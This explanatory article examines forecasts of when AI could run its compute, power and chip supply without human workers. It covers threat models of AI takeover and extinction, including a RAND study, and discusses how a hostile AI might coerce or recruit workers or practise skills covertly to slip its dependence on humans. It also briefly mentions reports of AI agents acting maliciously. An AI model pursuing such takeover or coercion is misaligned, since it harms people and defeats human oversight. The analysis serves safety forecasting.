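# Forecasting when AI could sustain its own compute and power without humans

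## Why AI's dependence on human labor matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on computer chips in data centers, the power stations and lines that feed those buildings, and the factories and mines that supply the parts. People operate, repair and replace almost all of this equipment. Self-sufficient AI systems, together with the machines, power and factories they need, could keep running and copying themselves if every human vanished. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters in a January 2026 newsletter post. She wrote that AI clearly lacked the necessary capabilities at that time.

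When AI could reach this milestone matters to a long-running dispute about whether it could seize power from people or kill them. Today, an AI system that killed the people who maintain its infrastructure would soon stop working. Some writers find this reassuring, but how reassuring it should be depends on how much of the work people still do and how soon machines could take it over.

### From the rack to the mine

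An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. The most capable models need many specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit in servers stacked in racks. When a server fails, a technician pulls it from the rack and puts in another. Electricians maintain the building's power equipment, and cooling mechanics keep the chips from overheating, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat.

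A data center's electricity comes from an outside grid. Operators run the power plants, and crews repair the power lines and the fiber-optic links that connect the data center to its users. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, points out in a blog post that a grid has countless parts that can break, and that people also make the replacements. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, wrote in his newsletter Understanding AI that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failing server. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) considers this dependence from governments' point of view. It argues that whoever can provide power, cooling, connectivity and operational control has leverage over AI, and that grids and substations take far longer to expand than computing does.

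Then there are the chips themselves. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years, so even a data center with steady power and excellent technicians would run out of working hardware unless somebody kept making more. The chain that makes it is long. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) follows it through chip design, design software, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly, and finds several stages where a handful of firms have no ready substitute:

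- The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to the fabrication and packaging of advanced chips.
- A few Korean and American firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

Each of these firms employs engineers and technicians with tacit knowledge that no manual contains. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Lee asks what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong with the wrong ones. This is a guess, and Lee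 says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view on how much automation would help it.

Cotra traces AI's supply chain from the specialized mines that yield quartz pure enough for semiconductors, through silicon wafers and chips, to the very large buildings that house the chips and need new sources of power. This work requires miners, truck drivers, and construction workers. Lee adds that the labor is scattered, so if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automating physical production, also includes the machine tools and dies that chip factories use and the roads and bridges that connect the sites, which need crews of their own.

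### The physical-barrier argument

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described losing a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that in such a case the AI would probably lose too. The people who run the grid and make the GPUs would be among the dead, and the machines would follow them. This is the core of what can be called the physical-barrier argument. Spelled out, it has three premises:

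1. AI systems run on equipment that breaks down and wears out, so they keep running only while someone or something repairs and replaces it.
2. People do work that is essential to this repair and replacement, and machines cannot yet do it in their place.
3. An AI system with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.

Therefore, as long as the second premise stays true, an AI system with long-term goals cannot safely remove people or defy them so badly that they stop working for it.

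AI Impacts argues only the part about killing. The part about defiance rests on the same premises, plus the fact that living workers can refuse to work. The third premise limits the argument to systems with long-term goals. AI Impacts concedes that a system without such goals might destroy its own support regardless of the consequences, and compares this to murder-suicide among humans. It adds that such a system would also have less reason to gather power.

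The post then considers several ways an AI might get around the barrier. A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would be risking its existence on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would not remove this problem, since most people have such hands and still cannot run a chip factory. The AI might practice first, but people would then have a fair chance of noticing, because making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid is much easier to detect than lying about its intentions. Or it might persuade or coerce the skilled workers into carrying on. That would require the cooperation of many people across the world, which AI Impacts considers much harder to secure than that of a small, chosen group. One reader objected that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses partial solutions that a motivated planner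 would find.

In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee used similar reasoning to argue that the right response to the danger is to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, rather than to try to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. One reader went further and wanted governments to consider banning robots dexterous enough to do repair work, so that computers would still need people.

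### RAND's study of extinction risk

The best-known study to include this dependence in a wider analysis is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the American research organization RAND published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill every human, but not whether it would want to, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

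They examined three ways an AI might try to kill everyone. They found that nuclear war could not do it, because humanity is too large and dispersed for the world's 12,000 or so warheads, even with the nuclear winter that would follow. Engineered disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The third method was to heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable, if the AI could get that much made without anyone stopping it.

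From these cases the team drew four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective to do so;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four abilities would fail. The disease scenario shows why the last is necessary. Killing isolated survivors would take further action after most people were already dead, and by then the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down," according to a passage from the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer still thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally, but he argues against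 halting AI development to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe.

Critics of the study object mainly to its focus on extinction. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they mean to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that had taken control in a comparable way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace, or never. The critics also see no reason why a system much more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to three methods the researchers already knew about.

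The objection about control matters most for the question of maintenance, because a conquered population can still fix power lines. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a requirement for killing everyone, but also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while people kept doing key physical tasks for them. RAND's maintenance condition applies to extinction, and RAND did not set out to determine whether a similar condition applies to a takeover that leaves the workforce alive.

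### An argument with an expiry date

Any protection people get from AI's dependence on their labor is temporary. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls the relationship between AI and people symbiotic and says that AIs that exterminated humanity would be committing mass suicide. One reader replied that this was probably true today, but that if machines kept improving, they would eventually be able to maintain and extend the mines, factories and power systems that support them. Another described a sequence in which AI builds robots that can handle maintenance and power generation, has them build a factory for more robots, and gets rid of people once they are no longer necessary.

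The essay and the replies are compatible. The argument's second premise describes what machines can do now, and it could become false. The argument's value therefore depends on how long the premise stays true, and informed people disagree about that by decades. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. A government that relied on AI's need for human labor would have about a decade to find something better if Cotra is right, and perhaps two generations if Lee is right.

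Several developments could change when AI stops needing human labor. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots already in use serve a hostile AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that today's most capable systems are unusually dependent on scarce chips and large buildings, but that if capable AI came to need fewer resources, its physical dependence would fall toward that of ordinary software.

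Human leverage is the power people hold over AI systems because they could withhold labor those systems need. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the word more broadly and counts the costs people could impose on an AI in a conflict as well as its dependence on what they supply. His model puts a number on the dependence. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that would remain if people no longer received enough to go on supporting it; at 0 the AI can achieve nothing alone, and at 1 it loses nothing. People need a certain share of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and a certain share to keep their labor and infrastructure going. Call the larger of the two m. If the AI cares nothing for people, a division of resources that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only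 while

θ < 1 − m.

Suppose m is 0.2. Once the AI could manage four fifths of its output unaided, giving people a fifth of everything would cost it as much as their help was worth. Leverage of this kind therefore runs out somewhat before the AI is fully independent. The AI's capability does not appear in the condition at all, so a brilliant system that could not run its own supply chain would still have reason to trade. (That a good bargain exists does not mean the two sides would reach it, and in Mohseni's illustrative scenario the actual bargain turns bad for people earlier.)

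The period of leverage is the time between AI becoming able to threaten human control and AI no longer needing human labor. Its start depends largely on AI's cognitive abilities. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and that doing so would take large improvements in long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The end of the period depends on AI's ability to do physical work, which has progressed much more slowly.

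By December 2026 the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. No robot works nearly as well in a mine or on a power line. Companies make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but Cotra and Lee agree that the machines are not yet very useful. Cotra mostly blames the software that controls them, while Lee points to clumsy hands, high repair costs and short working lives. The roboticist Ryan Julian, in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, starts with the physical difficulty of coping with the real world's variety. A shortage of training data may also hold robots back. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, cites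 a finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading AI models in other areas. Data seems to be scarcer than computing power, and the note suggests that this could change quickly as companies put more robots to work.

Nobody knows how long the lag will last, so it helps to consider two cases. On a short robotics timeline, robots that can do most manual industrial work exist by the early 2030s, while on a long one they don't exist until the mid-2040s or later. In either case, AI could become self-sufficient only after manufacturers had built such robots in very large numbers and the owners of mines, power grids and chip factories had put them to work.

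## Deciding what counts as running without humans

A forecast of when AI could do without people depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as doing without them. In a debate with Cotra, Lee said that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions exactly. He thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do all the same work at a reasonable cost. He also expected 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype of a humanoid robot with all of a person's abilities and the existence of 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable ones. Two forecasters who agree with Lee could still give dates a decade or two apart if one is predicting when the prototype will exist and the other is predicting when there will be a billion robots.

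In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast, the number of years within which they think it is as likely as not to arrive.

### If everyone vanished

Cotra considers AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. She proposed this test during an argument over whether Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, was already artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI tend to rely on phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks," which people interpret very differently. Cotra wanted a milestone that would make disagreements explicit.

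She cites a similar test by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to Coinlive, Buterin would count an AI as AGI if it could carry on civilization by itself after all humans disappeared, given a robot body to control. He concedes that this would be very hard to measure. His test assumes the robot body, an important difference from Cotra's, which counts only the machines that would actually be there.

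Both tests have a yes-or-no answer, but automation usually comes by degrees. Cotra's later post therefore sets out three thresholds, which apply to any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** machines alone can produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output.

Farming is heavily mechanized but still far from adequacy. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machines, but they would fall by 100 percent without people, because no tractor or combine harvester runs a farm alone. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner no longer improves a chess computer's play. Buterin also uses chess to illustrate what he calls superintelligence, the point at which people no longer add to productivity.

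The relevant sector is AI production, which covers everything that makes and runs AI hardware, from mines and chip factories to power plants and data centers. Cotra places supremacy in AI production well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI. Adequacy is harder to place, and AI may reach it without anyone noticing. Cotra makes this point about AI research, arguing that when AI agents can first barely do it alone, no company will hand it over to them because they would do it so badly. The same should hold for chips, since no manufacturer would remove its whole staff to test whether machines could make a few poor chips without them.

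Making enough chips at first doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose that people and machines together make 10 million AI chips a year and each chip lasts six years, so about 60 million are in use. If machines alone could make 2 percent as many, or 200,000 a year, the number in use would shrink toward 1.2 million. That might still be enough for a small AI population. But if the chipmaking machines wore out faster than other machines could replace them, chip production would eventually stop.

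### Survival, deployment and the last few people

A forecaster has to decide whether an AI must grow or only survive. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, from a 1980 NASA summer study, treats repair, replication and growth as separate behaviors, and a machine system could manage one without the others. Cotra requires growth. In her account, the AI would need swarms of robots to maintain the power supply and buildings just to avoid a shutdown, and growing would also require new mines, chip factories and power plants. Over the long run, the AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

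An AI could pose some dangers without being able to grow indefinitely. A system would meet RAND's requirement that an AI keep operating without human maintainers if it lasted long enough to kill the survivors, even if it broke down permanently a few years later. Somebody worried about extinction should therefore forecast when an AI could survive for a few years, as well as when it could grow indefinitely. The first milestone would come earlier, perhaps much earlier.

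AI may also be able to do a job before it is deployed to do it. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots while people still do the work. If the people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed, though she says it might find a creative solution. She prefers to count deployment because she expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies already automate their own research as fast as they can, and they could buy or build parts of the supply chain that moved too slowly. This argument is more convincing for chip designers than for electric utilities, which answer to regulators and keep equipment for decades. Lee expects a longer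 gap, estimating that scaling up robots would take 10 to 20 years.

The last choice is how many people may remain. The word "unmanned" has long been used for factories that keep some staff. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC was about to open, in which robots would make other robots. It was supposed to be the first unmanned factory in the machinery industry, but it would have 100 supervisory staff. A Japanese government study of the 1970s, "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing," planned for a crew of 10 in place of about 750 workers.

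These are enormous savings of labor, but a factory that needs 10 people will probably stop without them. A small crew also means that very few people have leverage. Cotra points out that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, an AI might get by with a few whom it had coerced or who had willingly joined it. They wouldn't need to be experts, because in AI-directed human labor, AI systems supply the expertise and people do physical work on their instructions, as in Lee's society of cameras and earpieces (which he thought would take tens of millions of people). Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout AI production and nobody knows how irreplaceable they are.

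### Closure and the parts a factory can't make

Closure is the share of a production system's own parts and materials that the system can make for itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, suggest imagining a factory broken down into its components. If the factory can't make every one of them, its closure is only partial, and it can't copy itself unless somebody supplies the rest. The factory also needs enough energy, and enough information to control the work. Drawing on the NASA study, they separate three questions: whether the system can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. An industry that could build a new lithography machine, but only after the last of the old ones had broken down, would fail on speed alone.

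A system can have high closure and still need many workers. A century ago, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit made cars from iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure for making cars, but a huge workforce ran it. They also count the whole American factory system as proof that full closure is possible, since its factories collectively produce more factories. Self-sufficient AI would need that kind of closure with machines doing all the labor.

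Starting from nearly finished parts can also exaggerate closure. The NASA study describes a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. A working robot that plugs a fuse into its neighbor has, in a trivial sense, reproduced. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) ranks assembling a few complex parts as a low degree of self-replication and making a copy from raw materials as the highest. Existing machines are near the bottom of this scale. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), the first version of RepRap, a 3D printer that makes some of its own components, could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics.

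The last few percent of closure are usually the hardest to reach. For three lists of materials that a lunar factory might need, the NASA team found that processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of useful output would give more than 90 percent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a list of 18 chemical elements and almost 3,000 for a list of 84. Earth has much richer ores than the Moon, so these numbers don't apply here, but a few rare ingredients would still account for most of the extra work.

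Designers of space factories have generally planned to import the parts that are hard to make, which they call "vitamin parts." The main ones are microelectronics, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would make its own mechanical components but carry its chips, sensors and solar cells from Earth.

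If people vanished, AI would have a stockpile of vitamin parts, the ones it couldn't make itself, and no one to supply more. Growth would use up the stockpile quickly. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) identifies this problem for a growing industry on the Moon. Suppose an automated industry could make everything except chips and had stored enough chips to build ten more copies of itself. Its first three doublings would use seven copies' worth (1 + 2 + 4), leaving three when the fourth doubling needed eight. An industry with 96 percent closure could therefore seem to be succeeding until shortly before it stopped growing.

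### A ladder with five stages

Dividing self-sufficiency into stages helps specify what is being forecast. A system passes one of the stages below only if it also passes every earlier one. During a test, nobody may enter the sites, operate machines remotely or give advice. The survival times are rough estimates based on how long equipment lasts, and they assume that the AI does not advance to a later stage.

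| Stage | Test | Survival if people vanished |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data centers | For a year, machines replace every failed part in a large data center, using only spares already in storage. | Days to weeks |
| 2. Power | For a year, machines run a region's power plants, supply their fuel and repair the grid, including storm damage. | One to five years |
| 3. Robots and machine parts | Starting from raw materials, machines make robots and spare parts at least as fast as the old ones wear out. Chips may come from a stockpile. | Five to fifteen years |
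| 4. Chips | Machines make chips from mined materials at least as fast as chips fail, and replace worn-out chip-making equipment. | Decades or longer |
| 5. Growth | Machines double the stock of chips, robots and power supply, then double it again, without relying on any stockpile. | No fixed limit |

An AI at the data-center stage would barely outlast one with no robots, since both would depend on a grid that nobody was running. Backup generators would add a few days. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer.

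Once machines could keep the power on, the robots would probably be the first thing to wear out. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. The AI might last several years with a large fleet and plenty of spare motors, but much less with a small fleet.

The robot stage requires a real manufacturing industry, because assembling robots from purchased joints would count for only a little more than plugging in fuses. One component to check is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong and accurate movement. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) account for component supply when they estimate how many robots the industry could make. An AI that could make all the mechanical parts would still run out of chips, both in its data centers and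 in its robots. AI Impacts' figure that a GPU lasts five to seven years suggests the lower end of the estimate in the table. Keeping spares switched off and running fewer chips at a time could make the chip supply last longer.

At the chip stage, ordinary wear would no longer limit how long the AI could run. An exhausted mine, a severe solar storm, or a mistake that nobody alive knew how to correct could still stop it. Growth would reduce these risks somewhat, since an AI with many mines and factories could lose a few and keep running. Cotra's self-sufficient AI belongs at the growth stage, and she imagines it continuing for centuries. AI production could reach adequacy slightly before the chip stage, at a point when machines alone could make some chips but too few to replace the ones that failed.

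The stages are ordered by how soon a failure in each would stop the AI, but they could arrive in a different order. Chip factories are already highly automated, and robots might run one before they could fix a power line in a storm.

The survival times also serve as deadlines. An AI at the power stage would have perhaps one to five years to learn to make robots before too many of its existing ones broke down. If it met that deadline and then built a chip supply before its chips failed, it would have been self-sufficient from the start in Cotra's sense, even though no robot had made a chip by the day people vanished. So a very capable AI might need much less deployment before that day than the upper stages suggest, while one that learned slowly would need nearly all of it.

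### Asking chatbots how hard it would be

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) instead divides the problem by technology. Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT what AI and robots would need to persist without human help, and combined its answers with his own knowledge into a list of 21 technologies. They include self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, recognition and ethical judgment.

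He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate each technology's difficulty from 1, for problems solvable within a few years, to 5, for those that might take more than a century. They gave separate ratings for AI with people on hand, with remote human support, with no support on Earth and with no support in space. In four of the five runs, every technology became harder as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology.

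The fifth run, which was the second with Gemini, reversed the order, rating the technologies as hardest with full human support and easiest for AI alone in space. Yamakawa suggests reasons this might be true, such as abundant solar energy and the absence of regulations, but Gemini may simply have mixed up the columns of the table he had asked it to fill in. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone. This is the method's basic weakness, because the models were recalling what people had written about these technologies, not measuring anything. Agreement among the other four runs adds little because the models learned from much the same text, and in one of those runs ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the predictions too much. His list is still useful because it includes jobs that are easy to forget, such as protecting equipment from weather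 and animals.

### Repairing a forecast question

Consider a question that somebody might put to a forecasting tournament:

> Will AI be able to run without humans by 2040?

One forecaster could answer yes because a data center had operated for a month behind locked doors. Another could answer no because chip factories still employed thousands of people. "Able" leaves open whether the robots have to exist, "run" gives no length of time, and "without humans" could describe FANUC's plant with its 100 supervisors. A better version would be:

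> If every human vanished on December 31, 2040, would AI data centers still have at least a tenth of that day's total computing capacity thirty years later? They could rely only on the AI systems, machines and stockpiles that existed that day, and whatever those went on to build. Five engineers, one each from mining, electric power, robotics, chip manufacturing and data centers, will inspect the main sites in 2041 and decide the answer by majority vote.

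Thirty years is far longer than chips last, so a stockpile alone would be very unlikely to keep an AI running for that long. The question measures computing capacity rather than the number of AI systems because, as Cotra notes, AI systems could at first multiply without new hardware by condensing themselves into smaller models. Changing "a tenth of" to "ten times" would make the question about growth instead of survival.

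Because nobody will ever run the experiment, forecasters would still partly be predicting the opinions of five engineers, however the question is worded. A question with an observable result has to be about a less demanding stage, such as the data-center stage, which a company could test by keeping people out of the building for a year.

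## Counting the people AI depends on today

To forecast when machines could take over the work behind AI, it helps to know how much of it people do now, but nobody seems to have counted. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asked for a detailed map of AI production that would show how many people, machines and power plants sustain today's AI systems, and how many people could die without those systems being affected. She guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people.

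She wants to track the number of people AI depends on as it shrinks, because an AI could coerce or recruit a thousand workers far more easily than a million. A million workers would be spread over many countries, and any one of them might refuse or raise the alarm.

Some studies cover parts of this workforce. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used job postings up to February 2026 to estimate American demand for people who design, train and deploy AI systems. These developers matter less here because AI is already taking over much of their work. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether the United States has enough skilled tradespeople to build its AI infrastructure through 2030. Neither study tries to count the workers who keep the whole supply chain running.

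### A rough count

A first estimate can assign AI a share of each sector's workforce. Some inputs are official statistics, but others are assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

**Data centers.** The closest official US count of data center workers is the 466,100 jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports for May 2026 in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. It includes many office workers who don't work on servers. The United States uses 36 percent of the world's data center electricity, according to a Gartner forecast in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). If other countries employ as many people per unit of electricity, the world total is about 1.3 million.

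Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, or 31 percent of all data center electricity. Cooling uses another 195 TWh, some of it for AI. Dividing the cooling electricity in proportion to the servers' consumption raises AI's share to 47 percent, or about 267 TWh. This is close to a figure based on chip sales. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including overhead, which is 263 TWh over a year at full power. AI's share of the data center workforce is roughly 600,000 people.

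**Electricity and fuel.** The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 76 million energy workers worldwide, but this includes people who make cars and insulate buildings. A better starting point is the 22.6 million who work in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage, a figure Balkan Green Energy News takes from the same IEA report. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. That implies a world total of nearly 28,000 TWh, of which AI now uses about 0.9 percent. The same share of electricity workers is about 200,000 people. Fuel supply employs somewhat fewer people than electricity. If it employs 20 million and a third of them supply power stations, AI's share is another 60,000.

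**Chips.** The SEMI Foundation, the charitable arm of the chip industry's trade association, projects that the industry will need 2.6 million workers by 2030. IBISWorld, a market-research firm, counts 3.2 million today, but includes makers of other electronic parts. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) reports that chip sales were $796 billion in 2025 and should reach $1.5 trillion in 2026, largely because of AI. AI may therefore account for half or more of the industry's sales. But sales are a poor guide to labor. Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) reports that American employment in semiconductors and electronic components fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400, despite the growth in sales. If the industry now has 2.5 million workers and a fifth of their labor serves AI, that is equivalent to 500,000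 workers, though any share from a tenth to a half would be defensible.

**Chip equipment.** Manufacturers sold $135 billion of chip-making equipment in 2025, according to the trade association SEMI (2026). Assuming $400,000 of sales per worker, including suppliers' workers, about 340,000 people make this equipment. Assigning a third of them to AI gives about 110,000.

The estimates for construction, mining and freight are the weakest. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies above $400 billion in 2025 and projects a 75 percent rise in 2026, to about $700 billion. If a quarter of that pays for construction, and one worker costs $250,000 a year, the spending supports 700,000 construction workers. That $700 billion is also about 0.6 percent of the world economy. Applying that share to an assumed 20 million miners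 (excluding fuel) and 60 million freight workers adds 120,000 miners and 360,000 freight workers.

| Sector | Workers worldwide | AI's share | Workers for AI | Smallest crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1.3 million | 47% | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| Electricity | 22.6 million | 0.9% | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Fuel for power stations | 6.7 million | 0.9% | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips | 2.5 million | 20% | 500,000 | 170,000 |
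| Chip equipment | 340,000 | 33% | 110,000 | 40,000 |
| Construction | estimated from spending | n/a | 700,000 | 70,000 |
| Mining, except fuel | 20 million | 0.6% | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Freight | 60 million | 0.6% | 360,000 | 120,000 |
| **Total** | | | **2.65 million** | **720,000** |

The total of 2.65 million is far below Cotra's guess, mainly because it counts only AI's share of each workforce, as if AI could keep 0.9 percent of the world's power workers and do without the rest. But a data center that takes 1 percent of a region's power still needs the region's control rooms, power lines and repair crews. Counting everyone in the first five rows, plus AI's share of the last three, gives about 35 million people, which agrees with Cotra's guess. This is probably somewhat too high for those sectors, since some of the power workers serve grids with hardly any data centers.

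It also leaves out the people who feed, house and treat the workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked Cotra how anyone could separate AI's supply chain from the rest of the economy, and there may be no clear way to do so. The tech trade association NetChoice (2026) claims that each direct data center job supports 4.5 others, for a total of 5.5 million American jobs. That implies a million direct jobs, more than twice the official figure above. Trade associations have a reason to prefer large numbers, and an industry can support jobs it doesn't need, such as those at a café near a data center.

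### The smallest crew that would be enough

Employment figures also include many people who wouldn't be needed just to keep today's AI systems running. Data center companies have salespeople, chip companies have teams designing phones, and most of the builders are employed because AI is growing.

The last column of the table is a guess at how many could not. For chips, the guess is based on the growth rate. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says that data center power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. If the stock of AI chips doubles in a year, that year's production equals half the final stock. If chips last six years, the industry has to replace only a sixth of the stock each year, which would take a third of current production. The table applies the same third to chip equipment, mining and freight. It also keeps half of the electricity and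 fuel workers, a quarter of the data center workers, and a tenth of the builders for repairs. The total is about 720,000 people.

An AI that only had to last a few years could skip chip production and would need perhaps 280,000 people for data centers, electricity and fuel. Running fewer AI systems would save less labor than it might seem, because a supply chain that makes a tenth as many chips still needs someone who can repair each kind of machine.

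All of these smaller crew estimates depend on AI somehow having its own share of the grid. They fit an AI with dedicated power plants better than one that draws on a public network, as most AIs do now.

An AI that relied on a human crew for decades would also rely on the schools and apprenticeships that train replacements. The IEA reports that in advanced economies, 2.4 energy workers are nearing retirement for each one under 25, and that two of every three people the industry hires between now and 2035 will replace a retiree.

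### Who could be replaced by a stranger

It also matters how hard these workers are to replace. More than half of energy workers are in what the IEA calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy. Energy companies already struggle to hire them, and the IEA finds that today's AI does little to reduce the need for them because their work is mostly manual.

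AI could still reduce how much these workers have to know. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* makes AI-directed human labor the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion, before robots take over the physical work. Someone who has never seen a transformer might replace one by following instructions through a headset, though probably more slowly than an electrician and with a greater risk of electrocution. The work would take as many people as before, and perhaps more, but the AI could choose them from billions of people instead of a few hundred thousand specialists. If the specialists went on strike, the AI could look for other workers, so humans could lose much of their leverage even if the number of workers stayed the same.

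How far this could go depends on tacit knowledge. Lee doubts that AI systems would know everything that experienced chip workers know. Cotra answers that companies will train AI to do these workers' jobs because it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could learn what was missing from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first. Learning this way takes time, which an AI may not have if a power station has just failed. Her second answer is more persuasive for chip factories, where a stoppage would take years to matter.

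### The last 1 percent

Cotra suggested in the debate that millions of robots might one day sustain an AI civilization with the help of only a few thousand people. Lee disagreed, because somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them, and similar jobs exist in mining, logging and elsewhere. A robot may be able to do 99 percent of such a job, but a person has to be there for the rest. Lee didn't know whether the number of people needed would be millions or hundreds of millions, only that it would be much more than thousands.

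The number of people AI would need depends on where the remaining work is as well as how much there is. If one percent of the work in 2.65 million jobs remained, it would amount to 26,500 jobs. But if those tasks arose unpredictably at 100,000 mines, substations, warehouses and other sites, and each site needed somebody available at all hours, AI would need about 420,000 people, because covering one post around the clock takes slightly more than four people working 40 hours a week. Most of them would spend most of their time waiting. If one person could look after ten sites, 42,000 would be enough. The total therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone must reach a broken machine.

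Lee also argues that AI that needed only a thousand people would hardly differ from AI that needed none. With so few workers to replace, the AI could use bad robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them.

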